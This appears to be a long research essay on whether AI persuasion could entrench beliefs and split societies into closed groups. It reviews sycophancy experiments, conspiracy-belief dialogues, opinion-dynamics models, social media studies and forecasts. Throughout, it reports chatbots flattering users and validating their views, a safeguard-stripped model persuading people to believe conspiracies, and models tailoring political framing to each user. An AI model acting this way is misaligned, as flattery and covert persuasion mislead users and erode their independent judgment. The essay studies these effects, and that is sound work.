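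Ruth reasons correctly from her beliefs, yet contact with doctors makes her harder to persuade. Adding medical articles to her news feed wouldn't help, but a doctor warning her against a profitable drug would, because a doctor bought by drug companies would never do that. Nguyen gives the example of Derek Black, whose family raised him to lead the white nationalist movement, and who left it after a Jewish fellow student began inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Rebuilding trust this way takes months and someone's goodwill, so it is harder than giving a person new information.

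### Four ways AI could harden beliefs

People may deliberately use AI to entrench their own beliefs. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes imagines a virtual preacher who helps believers keep their faith, and a bot that coaches people in anti-racism and tells them when to call out their friends. A believer could take a doubt to the preacher as soon as he had it. The system would know which answers had settled his earlier doubts and offer something similar, so the doubt might be gone before he mentioned it to a friend who shared it. After a few hundred such conversations, he would have a practised reply to most objections. Barnes cautions, however, that many absurd-sounding beliefs may mainly signal group membership, and that such beliefs change more easily and have less influence on behaviour. Someone who uses the bot to sound loyal may therefore be no harder to persuade than before, though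 Barnes thinks that the more people profess a belief, the more likely it is that some of them will act on it.

Training on user approval could have a similar effect without anyone wanting it, because people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Barnes expected assistants trained this way to learn to give strong arguments for the user's current position and weak arguments for opposing ones. The problem is made worse because asking customers whether an explanation was convincing costs less than having an expert check whether it was correct. OpenAI has acknowledged that some versions of its GPT-4o model were "overly flattering or agreeable", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

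A third cause is fear of manipulation, which gives people a motive to accept only what a filter from their own side lets through. If the filter also warns them about a rival group's messages, they are in Ruth's position, and each message that gets past the filter looks like further proof of the warning. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, people welcome technology that fixes their beliefs in place because they see it as protection from misinformation. But Barnes thought that filters that track the truth could protect people who adopted them before persuasion became too powerful. Past some point, whoever controlled the persuasive systems could take over any scheme for certifying honest ones.

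Parents and groups could also use AI tutors to pass on their beliefs. Many parents care about their children's politics. Barnes cites 2016 figures suggesting that about a quarter of people in the UK and 40 percent in the US would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. A teacher with thirty pupils has little time to notice that one of them has stopped believing what is taught, but an AI tutor could notice the pupil's hesitation and repeat the lesson. Barnes imagined that parents on the right would distrust tutors from big technology companies, and that someone else would sell them tutors that shared their views. But in her central scenario, an authoritarian state's AI tutors were not much better at indoctrination than its existing schools. One-to-one teaching and the removal of dissenting teachers helped only a little.

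### Which ideologies last

These mechanisms are relevant to Barnes's selection argument that persuasive AI could make truth matter less to an ideology's success. Truth currently helps an ideology because members may leave when its predictions fail and outsiders may join when its advice works. Tools that keep members from leaving would work whether or not the ideology's claims were true.

The conclusion depends on who uses the tools. Suppose two creeds have 100 members each. Creed A's claims are mostly true, so it loses only 10 members to creed B each generation, while the less truthful B loses 20 to A. After one generation, A has 110 members and B has 90. If both creeds had started that generation with tools that prevent nine-tenths of departures, A would have lost 1 member and B 2, leaving 101 and 99. A still grows, but a tenth as fast. If only B had used the tools, it would have lost 2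 members and gained 10, leaving B with 108 and A with 92.

Equal use therefore produces entrenchment without favouring the less truthful ideology. The result Barnes feared would occur only if the groups most intent on keeping their members were also the most eager users of the tools. She expected this because people generally want to entrench their ideologies and impose them on others. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it with AI.

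Accurate transmission has a drawback even when an ideology is mostly right. Children often remember their grandparents' creed imperfectly, and they may forget its worst parts, such as a rule against eating with the neighbours. A tutor that corrected every lapse would also prevent some improvements.

To confirm the selection argument, researchers would have to follow families for a long time. They could compare children taught by a creed's AI tutor with similar children in the same creed who had ordinary teachers, and record how many still held the creed at thirty and how closely their version matched their parents'. They would also need to know whether ideologies with more accurate claims still grew faster than others, and whether that advantage shrank where the tools were common. Barnes suggested starting with easier questions, such as how much people's beliefs change when they move to a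 new social circle and how much parents will pay for a school that matches their faith. A commenter on her report wanted historical data on the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda, and an estimate of how much censorship and propaganda matter compared with face-to-face conversation, chance and feedback from reality.

### Experiments with search and agreeable chatbots

The way people ask for information can narrow what they learn. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care or federal funding for sanctuary cities, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others put questions to a system built on a language model, with or without links to its sources. Although all the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic, people who used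 the language model asked more one-sided questions than those who used the search engine. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a language model that shared the user's opinion made this worse.

This is closer to a bubble than an echo chamber, because the participants hadn't learned to distrust anyone. The samples were small, and the researchers built their systems to resemble 2023 products. Later experiments have mostly examined how a chatbot answers.

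*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate some participants' views on gun control and to challenge others'. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot without any such instructions, and a control group chatted with it about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one reduced extremity by 2.28 points (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly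 more extreme.

Their third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, both of which agreeable chatbots provide. The facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for the enjoyment. An assistant that provides both could therefore harden a user's views and make the user want to return. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If people treat disagreement itself as a sign of bias, they are already some way towards the distrust that Nguyen described. But the shifts were small and followed brief conversations, and the work was still a preprint in January 2026.

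A chatbot's agreement can make people more certain even if they know that it is responding to them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, shows how this can happen even to a careful reasoner. They adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, and tested it on 557 people. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers", and a player guesses "even numbers going up by two". An assistant designed to be agreeable shows her 8, 10, 12. Among whole numbers from 1 to 20, there are 1,140 increasing triples but only 8 that fit her guess. If she assumes that the example was picked at random from those that fit the real rule, it seems about 140 times more likely under her guess than under the true rule, so she should become much more confident. But the assistant chose the example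 because it fitted her guess, so it is no evidence of which rule is right. An AI that gathers accurate examples of whatever its user already suspects could make that user very sure of something false.

There is similar evidence from conversations about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In one design, described in their 2025 preprint, participants discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds with either an agreeable or a less agreeable model. People who became more convinced that they were right may also have become harder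 to persuade, but because this design compared two AI models, it can't show how people's views would have changed without any conversation.

### When an agreeable adviser moderates people

The strongest evidence against the sycophancy mechanism comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, and whether to support a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without talking to anyone, while others talked to an AI for about three minutes before deciding. The AI was measurably sycophantic, as 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning.

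The conversations nevertheless brought people closer together. Without AI, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation, the gap was about a fifth smaller. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to grow. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the other 38 percent of considerations included things people had overlooked. Consistent with this, the AI made people more accurate on questions with right answers. When the researchers instructed the AI to be more agreeable, 77 percent of its considerations supported the user and the moderating effect disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than without a conversation.

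People also became more certain that they had chosen well. This differs from the harm in the number puzzle because the extra certainty wasn't tied to their initial leaning, and some of it accompanied better decisions. The more agreeable version is more troubling because it raised certainty further than the ordinary version did and seemed to improve accuracy less.

Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identities, and few people belong to a group defined by how its members invest. Their study also gave people three minutes of advice on each of six or seven separate decisions, which is a weak test of what happens when someone takes the same grievance to an assistant every evening for a year. Longer studies have begun, but they measure other things. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by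 Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, included a three-week study in a project with 3,075 participants, and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If talking to friends starts to feel harder, people may have fewer conversations in which someone they trust tells them they are wrong. That could make their beliefs harder to change, but this is an inference that the study did not test.

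### AI that loosens beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for persuasion, because believers often have an explanation ready for why experts disagree. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This is unusually durable, since the effects of AI conversations about policy had mostly faded within months.

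Later experiments suggest that the content of the arguments changes people's minds. Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a person. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the conversations were much less effective when the AI had to argue without facts and evidence. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that argument can't change false beliefs. Many of these believers may never have met a patient opponent who knew the details of their theory, which would put them in something closer to a bubble.

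The result has limits. A 20 percent fall leaves many people believing the theory, and everyone in the study had agreed to take part. Conspiracy theories also make factual claims that an AI can check, whereas a dispute about how much a country owes to refugees is partly about values. The believer must also be willing to listen to the AI. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with several personas, cites a 2025 finding that people resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them, because they see it as less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human source. But a group could teach its members to see an AI as a tool of their opponents. It would then probably persuade them less, just as ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

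Language models can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and told it to argue either for or against the theory. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Participants rated the version that promoted the theory more favourably. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, so they had not become entrenched, at least during the experiment.

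### What people choose

Since an AI can weaken or strengthen a belief, much depends on who sets its goal. The researchers set it in the conspiracy experiments. In ordinary use, developers set the defaults, and users decide which assistant to open and what to ask it.

In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the agreeable ones. Cheng and Lee's participants also trusted sycophantic models more. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly disliked the more agreeable version of the chatbot they tested. Participants rated it less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. The researchers also tested 54 other models and found no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

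These findings are compatible because the studies compared different alternatives. People may prefer an assistant that mostly agrees with them to one that argues, without wanting one that agrees with everything. Stakes could also matter. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stood to lose money by choosing badly, which gave them a reason to want the truth. A voter who is wrong about gun control suffers almost no consequences from the mistake, and may lose friends by correcting it. If so, the market could produce assistants that are honest about tax but tell users what they want to hear about politics.

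People were also less inclined to consult the AI on moral decisions than on other ones, and more inclined to when the question had a right answer. If this held outside the experiment, it would slow the hardening of values, though people who ask an assistant only practical questions may still let it choose their news. It would not protect a child whose parents had picked the AI tutor, because the child, unlike the adults in these experiments, may have no say in which chatbot to use next.

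## Fragmentation: societies divided into closed groups

Fragmentation requires both hardened beliefs and a loss of shared sources, common standards of evidence and willingness to be persuaded by other groups. The three losses can each happen gradually, and one can come long before the others.

Fragmentation differs from both ordinary pluralism and an even split of opinion. A city can contain Sikhs, Catholics, socialists and vegans who disagree about how to live, and having more outlooks does not make it more fragmented as long as these people can still sometimes persuade one another. A country divided 50–50 over whether to stop changing the clocks need not be fragmented, since both halves may read the same studies of road accidents. But a country where 95 percent of people share one outlook is partly fragmented if the other 5 percent belong to a sect that treats every outside report as a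 trick.

A religious farming community might keep its own schools, marry within the faith and own no televisions. This is pluralism, despite the community's unusual values, if evidence and arguments still get in and out. Its members might sell cheese at the district market and argue with their neighbours about a planned bypass. They might slaughter a cow when the government laboratory finds that it has tuberculosis, and each year a few of them might change their minds about something after talking to an outsider. It would become fragmentation if the elders taught that the laboratory faked its results to ruin them, and the farmers came to trust only their own test.

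Two parties that loathe each other but share every news source are hostile but not very fragmented. When unemployment rises, both accept the official figure and argue over who is to blame. This example is less clear-cut than that of the farmers, because hatred can make people less willing to be persuaded. If members reject a good argument merely because the other side made it, they have already lost part of what holds a society together. But they still have sources they both trust, so a third person could make the same argument and be heard.

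Surveys of polarization often ask how warmly people feel towards the other party. By this measure, two hostile parties would score as extremely polarized, but a closed sect whose members are polite to outsiders would be missed. To measure fragmentation, researchers would have to give members of different groups the same unwelcome finding from the same outside source and compare how many in each group accepted it.

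### From hardened beliefs to closed groups

*Risks from AI persuasion* describes a path to fragmentation in which each group adopts its own AI because it fears a rival's. The groups then lose the sources they used to share, and with them much of their ability to cooperate.

The fear doesn't have to be justified. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario it is partly justified, and people accuse their opponents of "mindhacking" and need protective filters to stay sane. But a rumour that a school's AI assistant turned a neighbour's son against his church could frighten parents just as much, even if the boy had stopped believing on his own.

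Separate AI systems would also make it easier for groups to live apart from the rest of society. Barnes observed that universities, newspapers and technology companies in the United States employ people well to the left of the typical American, so other views have too few talented people to write and argue for them. She thought AI could reduce that shortage, and it should do the same for any small group. Groups that close themselves off have usually had worse textbooks, duller films and too few people who can teach chemistry. An AI system that could write textbooks, make films and teach chemistry on demand would reduce these disadvantages.

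People who use different assistants can still rely on the same sources. Two rival assistants might check the same gauge when asked how high the river is. Their users lose this shared source only if one assistant stops checking the gauge or tells its users that the people who read it are liars.

Losing a shared source of information can prevent cooperation even between groups that wish each other well. Suppose two towns could build a flood barrier for £60 million, and a flood would cost each town £100 million. If both accept an engineer's estimate that there is a 40 percent chance of a flood that the barrier would stop, each expects to save £40 million for its £30 million share, so they build it. If the second town instead accepts its AI assistant's estimate of 10 percent, it expects to save only £10 million. Together the towns then expect to save £50 million, which is less than the barrier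 costs, so no way of splitting the bill would satisfy both. They could still trade, since a buyer and a seller only have to agree on a price. Disagreement about facts does more harm to joint projects whose value depends on those facts, and Barnes was mainly worried about one of these, the handling of dangerous technology.

The step from fear to separate systems needs the most evidence, because it requires large numbers of people to give up an otherwise good assistant and rely on their own group's. Someone who asks the church's assistant about prayer but uses a general one for taxes, medical questions and news has not closed himself off. The other steps are easier to accept, since distrust of the other side's media is old and common, and disagreement about facts could plausibly stop people cooperating.

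### How groups separate in a simple model

People can end up in closed groups without fear or propaganda. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, asked when people who influence one another end up in consensus, in polarization or in fragmentation. In their bounded-confidence model, each person's opinion is a number on a scale. In every round, each person looks at all the opinions within a fixed distance of their own, moves to the average of those opinions (their own included) and ignores the rest. If ε is that distance and xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, the rule is

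xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over every person j for whom |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε.

Suppose five people are discussing how much of a city centre to close to cars, from 0 to 100 percent. Ana begins at 10, Ben at 20, Chloe at 50, Dev at 80 and Eva at 90. If the tolerance ε is 15, Ana and Ben are close enough to influence each other and meet at 15, while Dev and Eva meet at 85. Chloe is too far from everyone to be influenced and stays at 50. Neighbouring positions are now 35 points apart, so nobody moves again.

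With a tolerance of 40, Chloe hears everyone and everyone hears Chloe:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| 1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 50 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 50 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Ana and Eva don't hear each other until the last round, after Chloe has drawn both of them inward until they are close enough to listen. If Chloe leaves before the discussion starts, the group splits into two camps, at 15 and 85, even with the same tolerance of 40, because Ben and Dev are 60 points apart. Chloe could also stand for a newspaper that both sides read. So in this model a society can split because people become less tolerant, or because it loses someone or something in the middle even though their tolerance hasn't changed.

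The split is permanent. Once the gap between two neighbouring groups is wider than the tolerance, each person averages only with people on their own side, so nobody can move into the gap. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) shows more generally that opinions always settle in a finite number of rounds and the final clusters lie more than ε apart.

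*When open mindedness hinders consensus* (2020) reports that large populations in which everyone is equally tolerant reach consensus once tolerance exceeds about a fifth of the opinion scale. In its own simulations, where tolerance varied from person to person, the results were much messier, and consensus reappeared at tolerance levels where equally tolerant people would have split.

Greater tolerance doesn't always help, either. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, wrote that the original analysis had suggested smooth changes as tolerance increases, when the changes are really "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". Jan Lorenz had shown this in 2006, and *A rigorous formulation of and partial results on Lorenz's "consensus strikes back" phenomenon* (2021) tries to make part of his finding mathematically rigorous. In a small example, one person starts at 0, one at 10, one at 20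 and five at 21. With a tolerance of 10, all eight agree after four rounds, at about 17.7. With a tolerance of 11, the person at 10 can hear the five at 21 from the start and moves to 16.9 in the first round. The person at 0 has only reached 5 by then, which is too far from everyone else to be influenced by them, and stays there permanently.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2017) proved in *Robust Fragmentation Modeling of Hegselmann-Krause-Type Dynamics* that the clusters eventually disappear if random nudges, however tiny, keep disturbing people's opinions. The nudges bring two clusters within range of each other, and they merge. In real life, a nudge might come from a kind neighbour or a chance remark on a train. The division lasted only in a version of the model where people had different fixed prejudices. If the model is roughly right, selective listening can start a division but entrenchment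 has to sustain it, at least over the very long run that the proof covers.

These results are far from a forecast, because nobody has measured ε for a country and real people sometimes move away from opinions they dislike instead of ignoring them. The definition of fragmentation also varies. *The bridges to consensus* (2021) uses the word to mean that no opinion dominates or that more than two do, which does not measure whether people still trust the same laboratory. The model shows that a filter that narrows what people will listen to, or a feed that drops the common newspaper, could divide people without anyone intending it. It does not show whether AI does either.

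### Print, radio and social media

In his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo cautiously offered two historical precedents, writing that "some have suggested" that the printing press contributed to Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century.

There is decent evidence that print helped a new ideology spread. Jared Rubin estimated in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. To separate the effect of the press from that of wealth or learning, he used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. His estimate doesn't establish that print caused the religious wars, which also involved dynasties, taxes and foreign armies. Print also gave Catholic and Protestant scholars some common sources, such as anatomy books and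 tables of the planets.

The evidence on radio fits the precedent less well. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse reception. Until 1933 the government's broadcasts opposed the Nazis, and radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote. Within a few months, after Hitler became chancellor and his party took control of broadcasting, radio was helping the Nazis. Their propaganda worked best where antisemitism was already common and backfired where it was not. The Nazis used radio to impose one outlook on everybody, which is nearly the reverse of fragmentation.

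Social media is the closest precedent and by far the best studied. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) found that liberal and conservative audiences in the US overlapped little, and that one part of the network had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no equivalent on the left. But political division could cause this segregation as easily as result from it.

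Researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments around the 2020 US election to test whether the platforms polarize their users. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that some of their 23,377 participants saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They found no measurable effect on hostility towards the other party, on how extreme people's views were or on belief in false claims. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some users posts in chronological order instead of ranked by an algorithm. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization, in positions or hostility, did not change detectably. Allcott,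 Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote, and again found little or no effect on either kind of polarization.

These results are strong evidence against the simple claim that a feed of agreeable posts makes people hate their opponents. Barnes had already written that social media probably doesn't increase polarization, and she wanted a higher standard of proof for such worries.

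These experiments are weaker evidence about fragmentation. They lasted only three months, late in a presidential campaign, when people are unlikely to change their minds. Each one changed individual users' feeds while their friends, newspapers and politicians stayed the same, so none could show what would have happened to a country without Facebook. The main political outcomes they measured were positions and hostility, but people can lose a common standard of evidence without becoming more extreme or more hostile. The null result also fits the bounded-confidence model well. If people ignore views too far from their own, showing them more of those views will do nothing, so this result is little evidence of how people's views grew so far apart.

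A later experiment did find an effect, though on hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show people on X (formerly Twitter) more or fewer posts expressing contempt for the other party. After ten days, their feelings towards that party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The tone of posts may matter more than which side they come from.

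### The internet Kokotajlo expected by 2026

Kokotajlo gave the forecast its most testable form in August 2021, in a story called "What 2026 Looks Like" that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In the story, AI-powered propaganda grows quickly from 2024. By 2026, forums, news aggregators and even email clients promote some ideas and suppress others, and the more advanced systems use their audience's reactions to learn how to push people towards approved views.

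In the story, a few huge bubbles have replaced many small ones, partly because the neural networks that run the censorship and propaganda are expensive. Small firms use Google's models and accept the politics that come with them. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" set of internet services, with its own email client, social network, payment processor and news aggregator, but the services have many bugs and their propaganda is years behind. Four regimes have divided up the internet: the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay mainly inside one regime's territory and conform their opinions to whatever it promotes.

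A reader objected at the time that culture doesn't move that fast. Kokotajlo conceded that predicting a complete right-wing set of services by 2024 was probably too bold, and that most of the Western right would probably still be on Facebook.

Five years later, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo said of AI propaganda and the split it was supposed to cause, "I think I basically missed this." Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised the story as almost entirely right but listed the missing rise in propaganda among the story's few errors. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that reason in steps, AI agents and the battle over chips, so his mistake was about what people and companies would do with the technology rather than how it would develop.

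Parts of the prediction somewhat resemble the present. Chinese and Russian censorship already divided the internet in 2021. Gab and Truth Social serve the American right, and many people on the left moved to Bluesky after Elon Musk bought Twitter. In 2022, when the fundraising site GoFundMe stopped donations from reaching a truckers' protest in Canada, donors turned to GiveSendGo, a Christian-run rival. Kokotajlo counted this as an instance of the trend. But these separations followed changes of owner and disputes over moderation, and owed little to AI. They were also limited. Kokotajlo pointed out that many leftists still use X, and said he would have claimed a success if the division between X and Bluesky had gone further.

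He is not sure why he was wrong. His usual answer had been that governments, parties and companies were slower to misuse the technology than he feared, but he told Collier that he had come to doubt this. Another possible reason is that many technology companies seemed to be openly on the left in 2021, and he assumed they would keep using better and better tools to favour their side. Instead that became unfashionable. Some companies moved towards Donald Trump and others became more explicitly neutral, which gave conservatives less reason to build their own internet. Training a system to change people's politics is also technically difficult, because a company has to measure whether it has changed them, and that is hard to do quickly enough to be useful in training.

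He also acknowledged that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. That is possible for covert propaganda, but the predicted territories would be hard to miss, because their populations would have moved to separate email clients and payment systems.

### Partisan and state-directed systems

Some AI products are openly partisan. Musk's AI company, xAI, markets its chatbot Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to assistants he considers "woke". Gab has its own chatbot, Arya, and Truth Social added an AI search tool in 2025. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Musk presented as a correction to left-wing bias in Wikipedia, although many of its first articles followed Wikipedia's text closely. Volunteers began writing Conservapedia in 2006 for much the same reason.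 It is still online but has never come close to replacing Wikipedia, even among conservatives.

Making a chatbot reliably partisan seems to be harder than marketing it as partisan. Collier said that xAI had tried with Grok and had only limited success, and that models from different companies tend to give similar answers on many controversial questions. Kokotajlo replied that a competent propagandist would avoid anything as clumsy as Grok bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, which embarrassed xAI. He said they would instead train the model to have a slight bias, detectable only in its effect on users over many conversations. He did not think companies were doing this, partly because no whistleblower had come forward.

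Governments also make demands about the values AI models express. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to exclude. The American order is narrower because it covers only what the government buys, but a company might find it easier to change its model for everyone than to keep a separate version for officials.

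State rules like China's could divide countries from each other more readily than they divide people within a country. A student in Chengdu and a student in Chicago may well use different assistants, and the one in Chengdu has little choice. Kokotajlo's map is accurate to that extent. But a Chinese developer told Collier that the Party's influence on Chinese models is a crude outer layer over models trained on much the same data as any others. Vox's *The hidden way dictatorships are shaping what AI tells you* (2026) raises the possibility that authoritarian states have also shaped ChatGPT's answers by accident, presumably because their media make up part of the text that models learn from.

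### One assistant for everybody, or one for each

Most users have gathered around a few general AI assistants. If people were choosing AI systems by their politics, large partisan assistants should have appeared by now. More than a billion people use chatbots each week, according to Vox. Collier described ChatGPT as so dominant among ordinary users that a rival's personality might barely affect the market, and she thought people mostly used Grok to search Twitter. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers in late 2025, 59 percent had used ChatGPT and 23 percent had used Google's Gemini, the next most popular.

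Direct data on political sorting is scarcer and would be easy to misread. A survey might find that Grok has more Republican users than Democratic ones, but Grok is built into X, so the difference could come from who uses X. It would be more useful to know how many people use only a partisan assistant. If 10 percent of adults used one and four-fifths of them also used a general assistant, only 2 percent of adults would rely on a partisan assistant alone, as Barnes's path requires.

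Concentration on a few products might even reverse some of the damage attributed to the internet. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) argues that the internet fractured people's sense of reality and that chatbots might repair it. In the five-person example, a general assistant would take Chloe's place as a source that both Ben and Dev will listen to, even though they won't listen to each other.

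That only works if Ben and Dev get the same answers. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) points out that a model can be moderate on average and still adapt to each user. It cites Karadal and Kekulluoglu (2025), who found that once a model has inferred a user's political leaning, it keeps to that leaning in later turns and adjusts its vocabulary and framing even on unrelated subjects. When a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can publicly correct it, but conversations with an AI are private. Two neighbours could both use ChatGPT for years and never learn that it had described the same bypass to them in different terms. Usage figures can't show this, because both neighbours count as customers of the same company.

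However, an assistant that adapts to individuals wouldn't necessarily create closed groups. Groups need a common doctrine and a shared idea of whom to distrust, while private conversations with an assistant might give each person a slightly different outlook. Neighbours can also compare the answers they get, which is harder when each has been warned that the other's assistant is dangerous. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether people will converge on a model's defaults or become more fixed in their own views. They think it depends on how personalized assistants become, how firmly users hold their preferences and what makes money.

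In 2023, Kokotajlo came to a simpler explanation for why users would stay with the big companies. He had expected people unhappy with the mainstream chatbots' limits to shift the market toward what they wanted. But only a handful of companies can build the best models, and a smaller model that caters to the dissatisfied will be worse at everything else, so most people will put up with the limits. On this account, the barrier to separate AI systems is mostly a gap in quality. A congregation or party that wants its own assistant has to ask its members to accept poorer help with homework, code and medical questions. If freely available models become good enough that members hardly notice the difference, that barrier will mostly disappear, and the present concentration of users in a few companies will be much weaker evidence that people want to stay together.

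## Whether leaders with cheap persuasion would divide or unite the public

In the bounded-confidence model, closed groups form without anyone wanting them. But governments and parties care what the public believes, and some will have good persuasion tools. In December 2025 the economist Nadav Kunievsky modeled how they might use these tools. In his model, a leader who rules alone pushes the public toward an even split, because a divided public is easier to swing later. A leader who expects to hand over to a rival may instead build a majority so large that the rival would find it too hard to overturn.

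### A leader without a rival

Suppose a country decides each year whether to open its border to the grain trade. Its farmers want the border open when harvests fail abroad, so that they can export at high prices, and closed when there is a glut abroad, to keep out cheap imports. The farmers' leader runs the government, but she needs majority support for whichever policy she adopts, and she can't predict next year's harvest.

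Let p be the share of the public that supports an open border. Each year, the leader sees the harvest and can then pay to change p. The cost, c, rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. She gains H in each year she gets the policy she wants. If the public is evenly split, she can choose either policy. Each year starts with opinion where she left it the year before. Let Δ be the largest shift worth paying for to get the policy she wants for one year, so c(Δ) = H.

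Kunievsky proves that a leader in this position never moves opinion away from an even split or past it. If 30 percent support an open border and she wants it open, raising support to 50 percent is enough. Raising it to 60 would cost more and gain her nothing this year, and she would have to spend more on persuasion to close the border after a glut. Keeping the public evenly divided makes it easier for her to change policy when her needs change. He also proves that when persuasion gets cheaper, she moves opinion at least as far toward the middle in a single step as she would have before.

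A small example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from Kunievsky, illustrates the size of these effects. Let the cost be k times the square of the shift, so that Δ = √(H/k), and let H = 1. The example covers two years, next year's gains count for 0.9 of this year's, and a glut and a failed harvest are equally likely. At the start, 70 percent of the public supports an open border, but there is a glut, so the leader wants the border closed.

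If k = 100, winning a majority for closure would cost 100 × 0.2² = 4, far more than it is worth, so she leaves opinion alone and gets nothing this year. Next year there is an even chance that she will agree with the majority, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to her now. If k = 10, the same shift costs only 0.4. She moves support to 50 percent, gets her policy this year and can be sure of getting it next year, for a total of 1 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.5, compared with 0.72 if she did nothing.

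The leader has a reason to weaken the majority even when it agrees with her. Suppose k = 10 and harvests have failed abroad, so she and 70 percent of the public want the border open. Her best choice is to reduce support for her own policy to about 64 percent. This costs her about 0.04 now and lowers her expected cost of a reversal next year by about 0.09.

The pull toward the middle is stronger for leaders who expect to rule longer. At k = 100, a leader who expected to rule forever would do better to spend 4 at once on moving opinion and have her way every year (a total value of 6) than never to move opinion (4.5).

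### Two leaders who take turns

Now suppose the farmers' leader governs this year and the millers' leader governs next year. Millers buy grain, so they always disagree with farmers about whether the border should be open. Persuasion costs the same for both leaders.

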